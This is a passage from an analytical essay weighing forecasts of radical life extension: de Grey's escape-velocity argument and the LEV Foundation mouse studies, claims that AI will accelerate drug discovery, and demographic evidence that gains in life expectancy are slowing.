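They would need a better treatment by then, but researchers would have had 20 years to find one. A two-year-old mouse with a year to live might gain two extra years from treatment, but it would be back in the same condition after about two years, when researchers would have made hardly any progress. De Grey therefore thinks doubling a middle-aged person's remaining life will be harder than doubling a mouse's, but multiplying it by ten or thirty will be much easier.

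De Grey supports the assumption of steady progress with the history of flight. For centuries engineers misjudged how hard it was to fly, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, improvements came at regular intervals. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after their first flight, the first jet airliner followed after another 22 years, and Concorde after 20 more. De Grey concludes that the timing of the first breakthrough is much harder to predict than the timing of later refinements. But his example conveniently stops at Concorde, which last flew in 2003, and today's airliners are slower. A technology can improve steadily for decades and then stop, and people whose lives depended on the next treatment would not survive a long pause.

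To work out how fast the repairs would have to improve, de Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix simulated the build-up of damage in a population in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (2007). They assumed that differences in people's surroundings have relatively little effect on lifespan, so that most decline comes from the side effects of metabolism, and that these side effects interact as they accumulate. The simulated ages at death very closely matched those in real populations where few people die of causes unrelated to age. When they added repair therapies to the simulation, they found that above a certain level of effectiveness, a plausible rate of further progress could extend life indefinitely.

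De Grey says in the book that the therapies would have to become twice as effective about every 40 years at first, and could then improve more slowly. By "twice as effective" he means that they leave half as much damage unrepaired. If the first therapies left half of the damage, those available 40 years later would have to leave a quarter. The unrepaired share would therefore have to fall by about 1.7% a year. This rate measures damage rather than deaths, so it can't be compared directly with a 10% fall in mortality, which sounds far harder to achieve. If damage builds up fairly steadily while the risk of death climbs exponentially, removing a little damage prevents a lot of deaths.

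The match with real ages at death gives the model only limited support, because it shows that the model can reproduce ageing as it happens now, when nobody has had any of the treatments. De Grey and Phoenix could not check the part of the simulation that matters for escape velocity against real data, because there was no population with repaired damage.

### His dates for mice and for people

De Grey has always forecast a result in mice first. In the 2004 paper he defined "robust mouse rejuvenation" as trebling the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain, with treatment starting only after two thirds of a normal life. He gave this "a high probability" within ten years, provided funding was adequate and focused, at perhaps $100 million a year. He was much more cautious about effective therapies for humans, which he thought would probably take at least 25 years (until 2029) and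 could take 100 (until 2104). He added that even the timeframe for mice "could be way off".

In 2004, de Grey thought the first human therapies would probably take at least 25 years. He sounded more confident in his essay for a 2005 conference, where he gave a 50/50 chance of creating them within about 25 years if the laboratory work got good funding soon. The extract from the 2007 book uses 2016 for mice and 2031 for humans, though only as an illustration. In it, he also wrote that he expected many people then alive to reach the age of 1,000.

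These dates are for a first set of therapies that would give middle-aged people about 30 more healthy years. If the therapies arrived in 2031, a person who received them could be a-mortal by 2050 in the sense Harari reports.

His recent statements are vaguer. In *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, presented at a conference in Dublin in August 2025, de Grey (2025) talked about reaching escape velocity "in the next 10 years or something like that". He gave no probability, and he was describing what experts might dare to say in public after a dramatic result in mice rather than making his own forecast.

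AI has almost no part in de Grey's argument. Journalists sometimes suggest otherwise. Wagh (2026), in *Humans Could Live For 1,000 Years by 2050*, grouped him with Kurzweil among visionaries who expect AI, cloud computing and robotics to extend life tenfold. In Dublin, de Grey relied on politics instead. He called COVID the best thing to have happened to the cause of longevity in a decade, because it showed that governments could get a vaccine developed and distributed in under a year, when the previous record was about ten years. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, he expects a striking result in mice to prompt similar government action. Experts would start giving dates, popular broadcasters such as Joe Rogan and Oprah Winfrey would repeat them, voters would demand action and governments would pay for it. The foundation's report on its first experiment mentions ChatGPT only as an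 example of a product that changed public opinion overnight.

De Grey's argument has many steps, and most of them have nothing to do with biology. A mouse that lives an extra year might not impress voters as much as he hopes. He has, however, been able to test the first step.

### The mouse experiments

LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* describes the first study, which ran from early 2023 until the last mouse died on 12 February 2025. It used 1,000 ordinary laboratory mice, half of each sex, and treatment began at about 19 months, which the foundation compares to the age of 60 in a human. There were four treatments:

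- rapamycin, a drug that imitates some effects of calorie restriction, mixed into the food
- a drug to kill senescent cells
- gene therapy with telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres
- transplants of blood-forming stem cells from young mice

De Grey counts the last three as damage repair. The telomerase therapy fits awkwardly with his own list, because WILT would remove every cell's ability to lengthen telomeres.

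Each sex had ten groups. One group received all four treatments and one received none. Four groups each received a single treatment, to check that it worked as earlier researchers had reported. The other four each received all but one, to show whether any two treatments cancelled each other out.

The mice that received all the treatments lived about four months longer. Researchers had achieved about the same gain since the 1950s or 1960s by restricting calories from late in life, and rapamycin alone also adds about four months. "So we were hoping to beat that, and we didn't," de Grey told his audience in Dublin. More mice survived into late life, but the oldest did not live much longer, and the foundation called the outcome a "qualified win".

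Among the females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together. Females given the three repair treatments without rapamycin kept pace with the best groups for a year, then died off quickly until no more of them were left than in the control group. The foundation concludes that repair works but wears off, so one round is not enough. Among the males, all four treatments together beat rapamycin for most of the study, which the foundation takes as clearer evidence that the treatments add to one another. In Dublin, de Grey had described the females as the "very clean result" and the males as messier. These two readings of the same curves are so different that neither deserves much weight without a full statistical analysis.

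The result fits poorly with de Grey's theory, because rapamycin, which produced most of the benefit in one sex, works by altering metabolism, the approach he considers a dead end. He can fairly reply that the repairs were not properly tested. The drug against senescent cells gave no significant benefit by itself, probably because it broke down in the gut before it could act, and the mice had received only one round of some treatments. Frozen tissue from the study could show how much damage the treatments removed, but the foundation says it lacks the $50,000 to $100,000 needed to begin the analysis.

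The target has also become easier. In the 2007 illustration, trebling the remaining life of a two-year-old mouse meant adding two years. The foundation now asks for 12 extra months in both average and maximum lifespan, which would double the remaining life of the mice. They must come from a strain that normally lives at least 30 months, and treatment starts at about 18 months. The first study achieved about a third of the new target and a sixth of the old one.

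LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* page describes a planned second study of 2,000 mice, with eight treatments in 20 combinations. All the mice except the true controls would take rapamycin and have a running wheel, so the study would measure what the other treatments add to a drug that already works. The mice would receive some of the repairs repeatedly. The eight treatments include another type of stem cell, a new drug against senescent cells, and partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that make old cells behave like younger ones. Others, such as the hormone oxytocin and a block on the inflammatory signal IL-11, change how the body regulates itself and are hard to describe as removing damage.

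The foundation first planned to start in the second half of 2025, if it had the money. LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* later gave mid-2026 as the likely start of the main phase, with significant results in 2028. If those results were dramatic enough for experts to begin talking about "the next 10 years", that period would end in about 2038.

### Whether the money came

De Grey's 2004 forecast for mice depended on funding of about $100 million a year for a decade. His programme has received far less. The first study cost $3.5 million, and he said in Dublin that he did not have the $5 million to $6 million needed for the second. LEV Foundation's *Donations from Didier Coeurnelle enable next phase of Robust Mouse Rejuvenation research* announced a gift of 200,000 euros that would pay for preliminary trials.

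Ageing research as a whole now receives much more money. According to The New Yorker, Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman have all funded it. Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024) report in *Inflated expectations* that the Saudi-backed Hevolution Foundation was to provide around $1 billion a year. De Grey says start-ups are now working on all seven of his categories, which was not true ten years earlier. But the money came late, and little of it went to testing combinations in mice, so the condition of "focused" funding does not seem to have been met.

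The forecast that mice would reach the milestone by 2014 therefore did not come true, but it did not strictly fail either, and it is little evidence of how well calibrated de Grey was. The experiment is more informative. With more money he could have run it years earlier and tried more treatments, but there is no reason to think the same four treatments would have worked better.

### The scientists who objected

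In *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress*, published in *EMBO Reports* in July 2005, de Grey (2005) accused his colleagues of causing deaths by avoiding public discussion of how to postpone ageing. A few months later, 28 scientists replied in the same journal with *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They included Huber Warner, who had run the ageing biology programme at the US National Institute on Aging, and several of the best-known researchers in the field. They pointed out that none of the SENS therapies had ever extended the life of any organism. They called SENS a farrago, or confused mixture, and considered it closer to fantasy than to science.

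De Grey replied in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), where he put the hostility down partly to how much his methods differed from the usual ones, and partly to a fear that he was making the field look disreputable. He restated his claim that SENS could prevent death from old age within decades. Warner published a second, more measured critique. De Grey welcomed its tone in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006), but argued that factual and logical errors had led Warner to think SENS too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing.

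The critics were right about the evidence in 2005 but would be only partly right now. Researchers have since reported that killing senescent cells or giving telomerase gene therapy lengthened the lives of normal, middle-aged mice. The effects are small, and nobody has shown that they add up to anything like what de Grey predicted. He also claims that mainstream researchers now agree with him, because the most cited paper on ageing this century, a list of the "hallmarks" of ageing, largely restates his categories. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* treats the two as competing frameworks, one a programme of repair and the other a classification of the processes behind decline. A scientist can accept that ageing involves several kinds of damage without believing that anyone will be able to repair them all by 2031.

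Researchers still disagree about how much they need to know before trying to treat ageing. Gems and colleagues argue that it is too early to move towards anti-ageing treatments because the basic science is still confused. De Grey told the Dublin conference that this was "bollocks". He argued that if researchers know what the damage is and can remove it, they do not need to know in detail how it arises or how it makes people ill. Not needing this knowledge is the most attractive feature of his approach, but the mouse study counts somewhat against his argument, since he said he had no real explanation for several of the results in males.

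### The Technology Review contest

De Grey had a more public dispute with *MIT Technology Review*. In February 2005 the magazine ran a profile of him by the physician Sherwin Nuland, who concluded that his strategies would not work. An accompanying editorial, *MIT Technology Review's Be Sane about Antiaging Science* (2005), called his claim that people could live for thousands of years absurd. The magazine then offered a prize to anyone who could show that SENS did not deserve serious debate. The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, each pledged $10,000, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. The five judges included the geneticist Craig Venter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Microsoft's former chief technologist, Nathan Myhrvold.

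Five teams entered and three met the rules, according to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. In July 2006 the judges unanimously decided that none had won. They thought the best entry, from the biologist Preston Estep and colleagues, gave many reasons to doubt SENS, but also found that nobody could yet verify the programme by experiment. Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* quotes Venter as saying that Estep's team had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, and that SENS's supporters had not made "a compelling case for it". The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, gave his half of the prize to Estep's team anyway.

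Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, rejected the verdict on behalf of his team and complained that the panel had no experts on ageing. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey suggests that his colleagues were very unwise to be so outspoken when such eminent judges found their arguments wanting. But the rules favoured de Grey, because his critics had to prove that SENS was not even worth discussing, while he did not have to prove anything. A radical idea can pass that test and still be wrong, and the judges themselves noted that most radical ideas are.

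### Steele's version without a complete repair

The scientist and writer Andrew Steele argues that people may reach escape velocity through a series of more ordinary advances. *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026), published in BBC Science Focus in November, gives the example of a child born in the 1950s. The new polio vaccine saves the child's life, statins prevent a heart attack in the 2000s, and a new cancer treatment arrives in the 2020s. Each advance only has to come in time to stop whatever would have killed the person next.

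Steele then estimates how long people have left to live. The average person in the world is about 30 and global life expectancy is about 73, which leaves a little over 40 years, and more for those who have already survived childhood. The figure is similar in rich countries, where the average person is about 40 and can expect to live to just over 80. He thinks a great deal could happen in 40 years, and cites recent successes with gene editing, stem cells and cancer vaccines. Unlike de Grey, he includes AI in his argument, saying it might speed up medical research.

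He does not need a complete list of damage or a breakthrough in mice. When he discusses ageing itself, he uses ten hallmarks instead of de Grey's seven categories, as he explained in Genetics Unzipped's *If I could turn back time*. He has also preferred to measure the distance to escape velocity in money, and in Chace's *Andrew Steele* he estimates that it may be only $100 billion away, a thousand times what de Grey wanted each year for work on mice.

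The headline is much bolder than the argument. Steele says that life expectancy now rises by a couple of months a year, so the pace would have to increase about sixfold. He accepts that current trends would add only a few years by the time today's 30- and 40-year-olds need them. He also mentions research that puts the limit of human life at around 150 years.

De Grey considers it hopeless to treat the diseases of old age one at a time, because the damage behind them keeps accumulating. The child in Steele's example survives polio, heart disease and cancer, but is now in their seventies, and their risk of death keeps rising. If de Grey is right, each life-saving treatment would add less time than the one before, unless some of the later treatments acted on ageing itself.

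## The argument that superhuman AI would speed up medicine

De Grey's and Steele's arguments both require medicine to improve much faster than it does now, but neither relies mainly on AI for this. Some scientists and heads of AI companies do, arguing that once machines are better at biology than biologists, decades of medical progress will take only a few years. Kurzweil's version of this argument depends on computers simulating the body well enough to replace most trials, while the newer version depends on AI doing the work of researchers.

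### A century of progress in a decade

The fullest statement of this argument is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, that can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to do. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought such AI could come as early as 2026, but he counts the years in his medical forecast from whenever it arrives.

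He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These are mostly new ways to measure or alter living things, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that more talent could produce them at least ten times as fast. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of the AI could pursue them at once. Ten times the rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

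Amodei's examples are all ideas that worked, so they don't show how many equally clever ideas failed when tested. But he does not claim that intelligence is enough. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Biologists lack clean data that isolates one cause from thousands of others, and some of biology may be too complex to predict. Laws and people's habits slow progress further. For these reasons, he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year.

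Amodei expects medicine in the compressed century to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argues that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling to 150 would continue the trend.

This is the weakest step in the essay. Life expectancy rose largely because fewer children died, and people who had already reached 70 gained far less. Amodei admits in a footnote that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but he trusts the trend anyway because smooth trends in complex things usually combine very different components. He also notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. Once people live to 150, he thinks, medicine may extend their lives faster than they age ("escape velocity"),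 though there is "certainly no guarantee" that biology allows it.

Amodei has kept to the forecast since. At Davos in January 2025, he said AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In November 2026, Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic* quoted him as saying that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. The same month, as Anthropic's shares began trading, he said trials and experiments would still take time but AI could speed them up substantially, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines*. The article also reports that Anthropic has opened its own laboratory and is developing drugs, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the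 forecast as well as a scientific one.

### Hassabis and Unutmaz

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that AI could solve all diseases in as little as a decade. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The news site Hvylya reports that he plans for Isomorphic to build a complete engine for designing drugs within five to ten years. AI would then have to shorten clinical trials, which he considers harder. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Says AI Could Shorten Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, from September 2025, he said he hoped to cut drug discovery to months within "the next couple of years".

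Nobody can check the ten-year forecast yet, but Hassabis has also forecast a much easier step, the start of human trials. In early 2025 he expected Isomorphic to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that he had moved the date back a year, to the end of 2026. When the company raised $5 billion in November, it had still not tested a drug in a person, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

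The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who has worked with OpenAI, connects AI directly to escape velocity. In the FoundMyFitness podcast interview *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, he says he expects it in eight to ten years, in the mid-2030s, and advises people to "try not to die for the next 10 years". He thinks doctors will be able to return an 80-year-old to the condition of someone aged 30 or 40 within 15 or at most 20 years.

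Unutmaz reasons that AI is improving exponentially and that biology will follow, so that in ten years a single year will bring as much progress as 20 years do now. His best evidence comes from his own work, where an AI model now takes minutes to analyse and interpret data that a PhD student had spent months on without fully understanding. This is a large gain in one part of research, but he gives no calculation showing how it would lead to longer lives, and the programme's own notes describe his claim as a forecast, not a quantitative prediction.

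### How much time faster research would save

Suppose a new therapy takes 12 years to develop, of which seven are human trials. If AI speeds up everything else by a factor of *k*, the total time in years is

*T* = 7 + 5/*k*

| Speed-up of everything except trials | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | None |
| 2 times | 9.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |
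| Unlimited | 7 years | 5 years |

A tenfold speed-up saves four and a half years, so the therapy arrives only 1.6 times as fast. An even better AI could save at most another six months. Halving the length of the trials would save another three and a half years.

Drug companies' forecasts are close to this. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI could reduce the average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. According to Flash.gr, he expects it to cut up to two years from the four that companies usually spend before human testing. The rest would have to come from the trials or the approval process. His colleague Fiona Marshall told Fortune (2026) that AI might eventually take five years off discovery, but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials.

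Amodei reasonably replies that companies can develop many therapies at once. His forecast is about how much progress medicine makes in a decade, and a long trial delays a therapy without reducing the number that follow it. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year from 2030, ten times as many would come out each year from 2037, even if every trial still took seven years. But hospitals would have to find patients and money for ten times as many trials, unless the trials got smaller or fewer failed. The oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee, who runs an AI drug company, says this bottleneck already exists. In Hindustan Times' *AI speeding up drug design; next step is faster, cheaper medicines*, he describes new molecules "getting blocked at the pinch point" where human testing begins.

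### What AI has done for drug discovery

The early stages of drug development have become much faster. Novartis told CNA that getting from the start of a project to a drug candidate now takes 18 months to two years instead of three years. Novo Nordisk has cut the time it spends designing, making and testing molecules from 64 weeks (eight rounds of eight weeks each) to about 12 weeks (about three rounds of four weeks each).

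So far, this has not led to a large increase in the number of drugs in trials. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were still at an early stage. By October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and some of these drugs had failed in trials. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill which the FDA is expected to decide on in early 2027. Its designers combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

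Rentosertib is a clearer case, because AI both picked its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of old age that scars the lungs. The company's software proposed blocking TNIK, a protein that researchers had not previously linked to fibrosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate drug, and that 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a safety trial.

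*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, while they continued their usual medicines. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. The medical news site AJMC reports that this volume rose by an average of 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186 ml) in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 ml (from a fall of 116 ml to a rise of 76 ml) in the placebo group.

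The difference of 119 ml would matter to patients if it lasted, but each group had only about 18 people. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 ml, which barely includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and a few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

A much better test began in September 2026, when the first patient received a dose. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years if all went well, so this last stage alone will take at least twice as long as the discovery did.

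AI has also become good at designing proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News. A protein drug must first bind to its target, but the tests did not examine whether any of these proteins would be safe or useful in a patient.

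An earlier OpenAI project with the company Retro Biosciences is more directly related to ageing. According to FoundMyFitness, a specialised model redesigned two of the four proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. Cells treated with the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the controls. These proteins could be useful for partial reprogramming, one of the treatments in the LEV Foundation's planned mouse study. But the researchers worked with cells in a dish, and reprogramming cells in a living body could cause cancer.

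### Why better molecules may not mean more medicines

Large gains in the speed of medical discovery have not previously led to more new drugs per dollar. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades chemists became able to make and screen far more molecules, and gene sequencing became vastly cheaper. The decline levelled off around 2010, but productivity did not return to its earlier level.

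The law shows that researchers can get much better at one step of drug development without getting more medicines at the end. It doesn't prove that AI will disappoint, because it measures drugs per dollar rather than improvements in health, and some of the fall came from stricter regulators and the difficulty of beating the good drugs already on sale.

Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug developer Insitro, explains why in Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. A drug works by acting on a particular molecule in the body, called its target. AI is getting better at designing drugs that fit their targets, but most drugs that fail in trials already do this well. They fail because researchers chose the wrong target. Narasimhan estimates that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, so an AI model has much less to learn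 from than it does in programming. Rentosertib is some evidence against this objection, since AI found a new target for it, but we don't yet know whether that target was the right one.

The best reply is that AI could reduce failures in clinical trials, which would help patients more than saving a couple of years in the laboratory. According to FDA figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1 trials, which test safety in small groups. About 33% pass phase 2, which looks for signs of benefit, and 25–30% pass phase 3, which tests the drug in large groups. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 6%.

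AI-designed molecules have done well in early (phase 1) safety trials. Mint's *AI is transforming the pharma industry for the better* puts their success rate at 80–90%, against a historical average of 40–65%, and cites a model in which this alone raises overall success from 5–10% to 9–18%. But the benefit depends a lot on the baseline. If the baseline is the FDA's 70%, raising phase 1 success to 90% would only increase overall success from about 6% to 8%. Doubling the phase 2 success rate instead would increase it to about 13%. Phase 2 tests whether researchers chose the right target, and Mukherjee says AI has not changed what he calls the "phase two coin flip". Narasimhan hopes overall success will rise from 8% to 12%, which would produce 50% more drugs from the same number of trials, far short of a tenfold increase.

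### Which trials could get shorter

AI can already save some time in trials by finding suitable patients and choosing doses. Sanofi told CNA that an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, saving at least a year. In the rentosertib trial, each patient has to take the drug for 52 weeks, which AI can't shorten. But AI could help with the work that takes up the remaining two to three years, which is recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting approval.

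Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Researchers need large groups to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and that about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very well. But the vaccines were unusually easy to test because many people were catching the virus, so researchers could see within months whether the vaccines protected people.

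Unutmaz's solution is a "digital twin", a computer model of one person's genes, metabolism, immune system and medical history. Doctors would try a drug on the model first, then run a small trial on the people the drug was most likely to help, which could shorten trials from years to months or weeks. He expects this within five to ten years and compares it to the way people come to trust self-driving cars after enough safe journeys. FoundMyFitness cautions that no such validated twin is available to consumers, and that researchers would still have to check a twin's predictions in people. Narasimhan agrees that trials could become much shorter if regulators were convinced that a model could reliably predict a drug's effects.

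Researchers could also save time by comparing treated patients with simulated or past patients instead of a placebo group. Mukherjee warns that this would bring back the bias that randomised trials were meant to prevent, which arises because doctors want their medicine to succeed.

### Why a treatment for ageing is slow to test

Treatments for ageing are harder to test than treatments for lung disease because their benefits take longer to appear. Suppose a group of 70-year-olds has a 2% yearly risk of death, which rises by about 10% a year, as under the Gompertz law. If a drug halved the speed at which they age, their risk would rise by only about 5% a year. It would be 5% lower than that of untreated people after one year, 22% lower after five years and 39% lower after ten. A one-year trial that counted deaths would almost certainly miss this effect, even though the drug would be a major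 medical advance.

The effects of repairing damage would show up sooner, which favours de Grey's approach. A treatment that made 70-year-olds biologically ten years younger would immediately lower their risk of death by about 63%. By the standard formula for trials that count deaths, a two-year trial of about 1,100 people would have a good chance of detecting this. If the treatment lowered the risk by only 20%, it would take about 5,700 people and five years. So Amodei is right that a very effective drug would get through trials quickly. But two years of results would not show whether the benefit lasts. In the LEV Foundation's mice, the repair treatments seemed to work for a year and then wore off.

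Unutmaz also sees that if a company claims its drug lets people live to 150, and tests it on people aged 100, it has to wait 50 years for the proof. He and Amodei would use surrogate measures, meaning signs of ageing that change long before anyone dies. Unutmaz suggests fitness, muscle strength and skin, which doctors could check within weeks. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important thing the field lacks. They would have to be hard to game, because a drug could improve the measurement without slowing ageing.

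Rentosertib shows the problem. Insilico reports that patients who took it appeared biologically younger on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body. Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, a doctor's newsletter, says that breathing and safety remain the decisive tests. Nobody knows whether people who appear younger on these clocks after treatment live longer. To find out, researchers would have to follow treated people for many years, which is the wait the clocks are supposed to avoid. AI might find better clocks in the records of people who have already died, but those records can't show whether the new drugs lengthen life, because those people never took them.

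### From a date for AI to a date for ageing

Parallel work helps least when each treatment has to build on the last, as in de Grey's account of escape velocity. Suppose AI as capable as Amodei describes arrives in 2030, and researchers need to see how one ageing treatment works in people before they can design the next. If each round takes seven and a half years, as in the calculation above, the first treatment is ready in 2037, the second in 2045 and the third in 2052. To keep people alive indefinitely, each treatment would have to add at least seven and a half years to their remaining lives.

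If trials took only one year, as Amodei thinks possible for very effective drugs, each round would take a year and a half, and each treatment would have to add only that much life. The third treatment would be ready in 2034. Shortening the trials therefore brings the third treatment forward by 18 years, while a five-year error in the date for AI moves it by five.

Short trials would also leave people unsure how much a treatment extends life. Amodei notes that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers, but that nobody would be able to tell by then.

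## The case of demographers and biologists against a-mortality this century

Demographers can calculate how large an effect a treatment for ageing would need to have, even before one exists. Death records show how fast mortality is falling and how much longer people live as a result. In rich countries, the chance of dying in middle and old age has recently fallen by roughly 1% to 2% a year, while reaching escape velocity would require a fall of about 10% a year.

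### Why it is hard to get from 85 to 100

Preventing a death adds less to life expectancy the older the person is. A baby who survives an infection may live another 80 years. The 70-year-olds in de Grey's calculation have a 2% yearly risk of death, which rises by about 10% with each birthday. If doctors save one of them from a heart attack, that person has an even chance of living another 15 years. Someone saved at 80 has an even chance of living about eight more years, at 90 about four, and at 100 less than two. Rich countries have already prevented most childhood deaths, so further gains have to come from people with fewer years left.

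In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, compares treating the diseases of old age to a game of Whac-a-Mole. Each mole is a disease, and in old age new ones appear faster and faster.

The Gompertz law shows how much mortality has to fall. If medicine lowers it by a proportion *p* at every age, everyone has the risk of a person who is −ln(1 − *p*)/*b* years younger, and life expectancy rises by about that number of years. With *b* at 0.1, the gains are:

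| Fall in mortality at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 78% | 15 |
| 92% | 25 |

A complete cure for a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add only about three years to life expectancy. To raise life expectancy from 85 to 100, mortality would have to fall by 78%, so that people of 100 faced the risk of death that people of 85 face now. That would take 150 years if mortality fell by 1% a year, 100 years at 1.5%, and 15 years at 10%.

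Observed trends are close to this arithmetic. *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a long-term study of Western countries in which mortality fell by about 1–2% a year. The paper uses the same formula, dividing the yearly fall by the Gompertz slope, and finds that the most common age at death in Germany is rising by about 14 years per century for women and 21 for men.

According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on the news site Lifespan.io, Olshansky and his colleagues calculate that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in deaths from all causes, which is what the Gompertz law predicts. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, about twice what the law predicts. The Medical Republic's *Life expectancy won’t keep going up the way it has* quotes them as saying that for a life expectancy of 110, death rates at all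 ages up to 150 would have to be 88% lower than the rate for 109-year-olds in Japan in 2019. Medicine would have to cure or eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

### The slowdown since 1990

These calculations come from *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which Olshansky and three colleagues published in *Nature Aging* in 2024. They define radical life extension as a gain of about three years in life expectancy per decade, the pace of much of the twentieth century. They checked whether that pace had continued from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) and in Hong Kong and the United States.

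Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years over the period studied, or about 2.7 months a year, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their progress recently. The data end before COVID, so the pandemic cannot explain the slowdown.

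Olshansky and his colleagues also estimated that an average of 5.1% of today's girls and 1.8% of today's boys across all ten populations will reach 100. The estimates are highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%, while those for the United States are 3.1% and 1.3%. The researchers then calculated that if radical life extension had continued, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120, and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that they had hoped readers would see for themselves that this was ridiculous.

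He thinks life expectancy is rising more slowly because medicine is now limited by ageing itself. The slowdown is well established, but there is good evidence that much of it has other causes.

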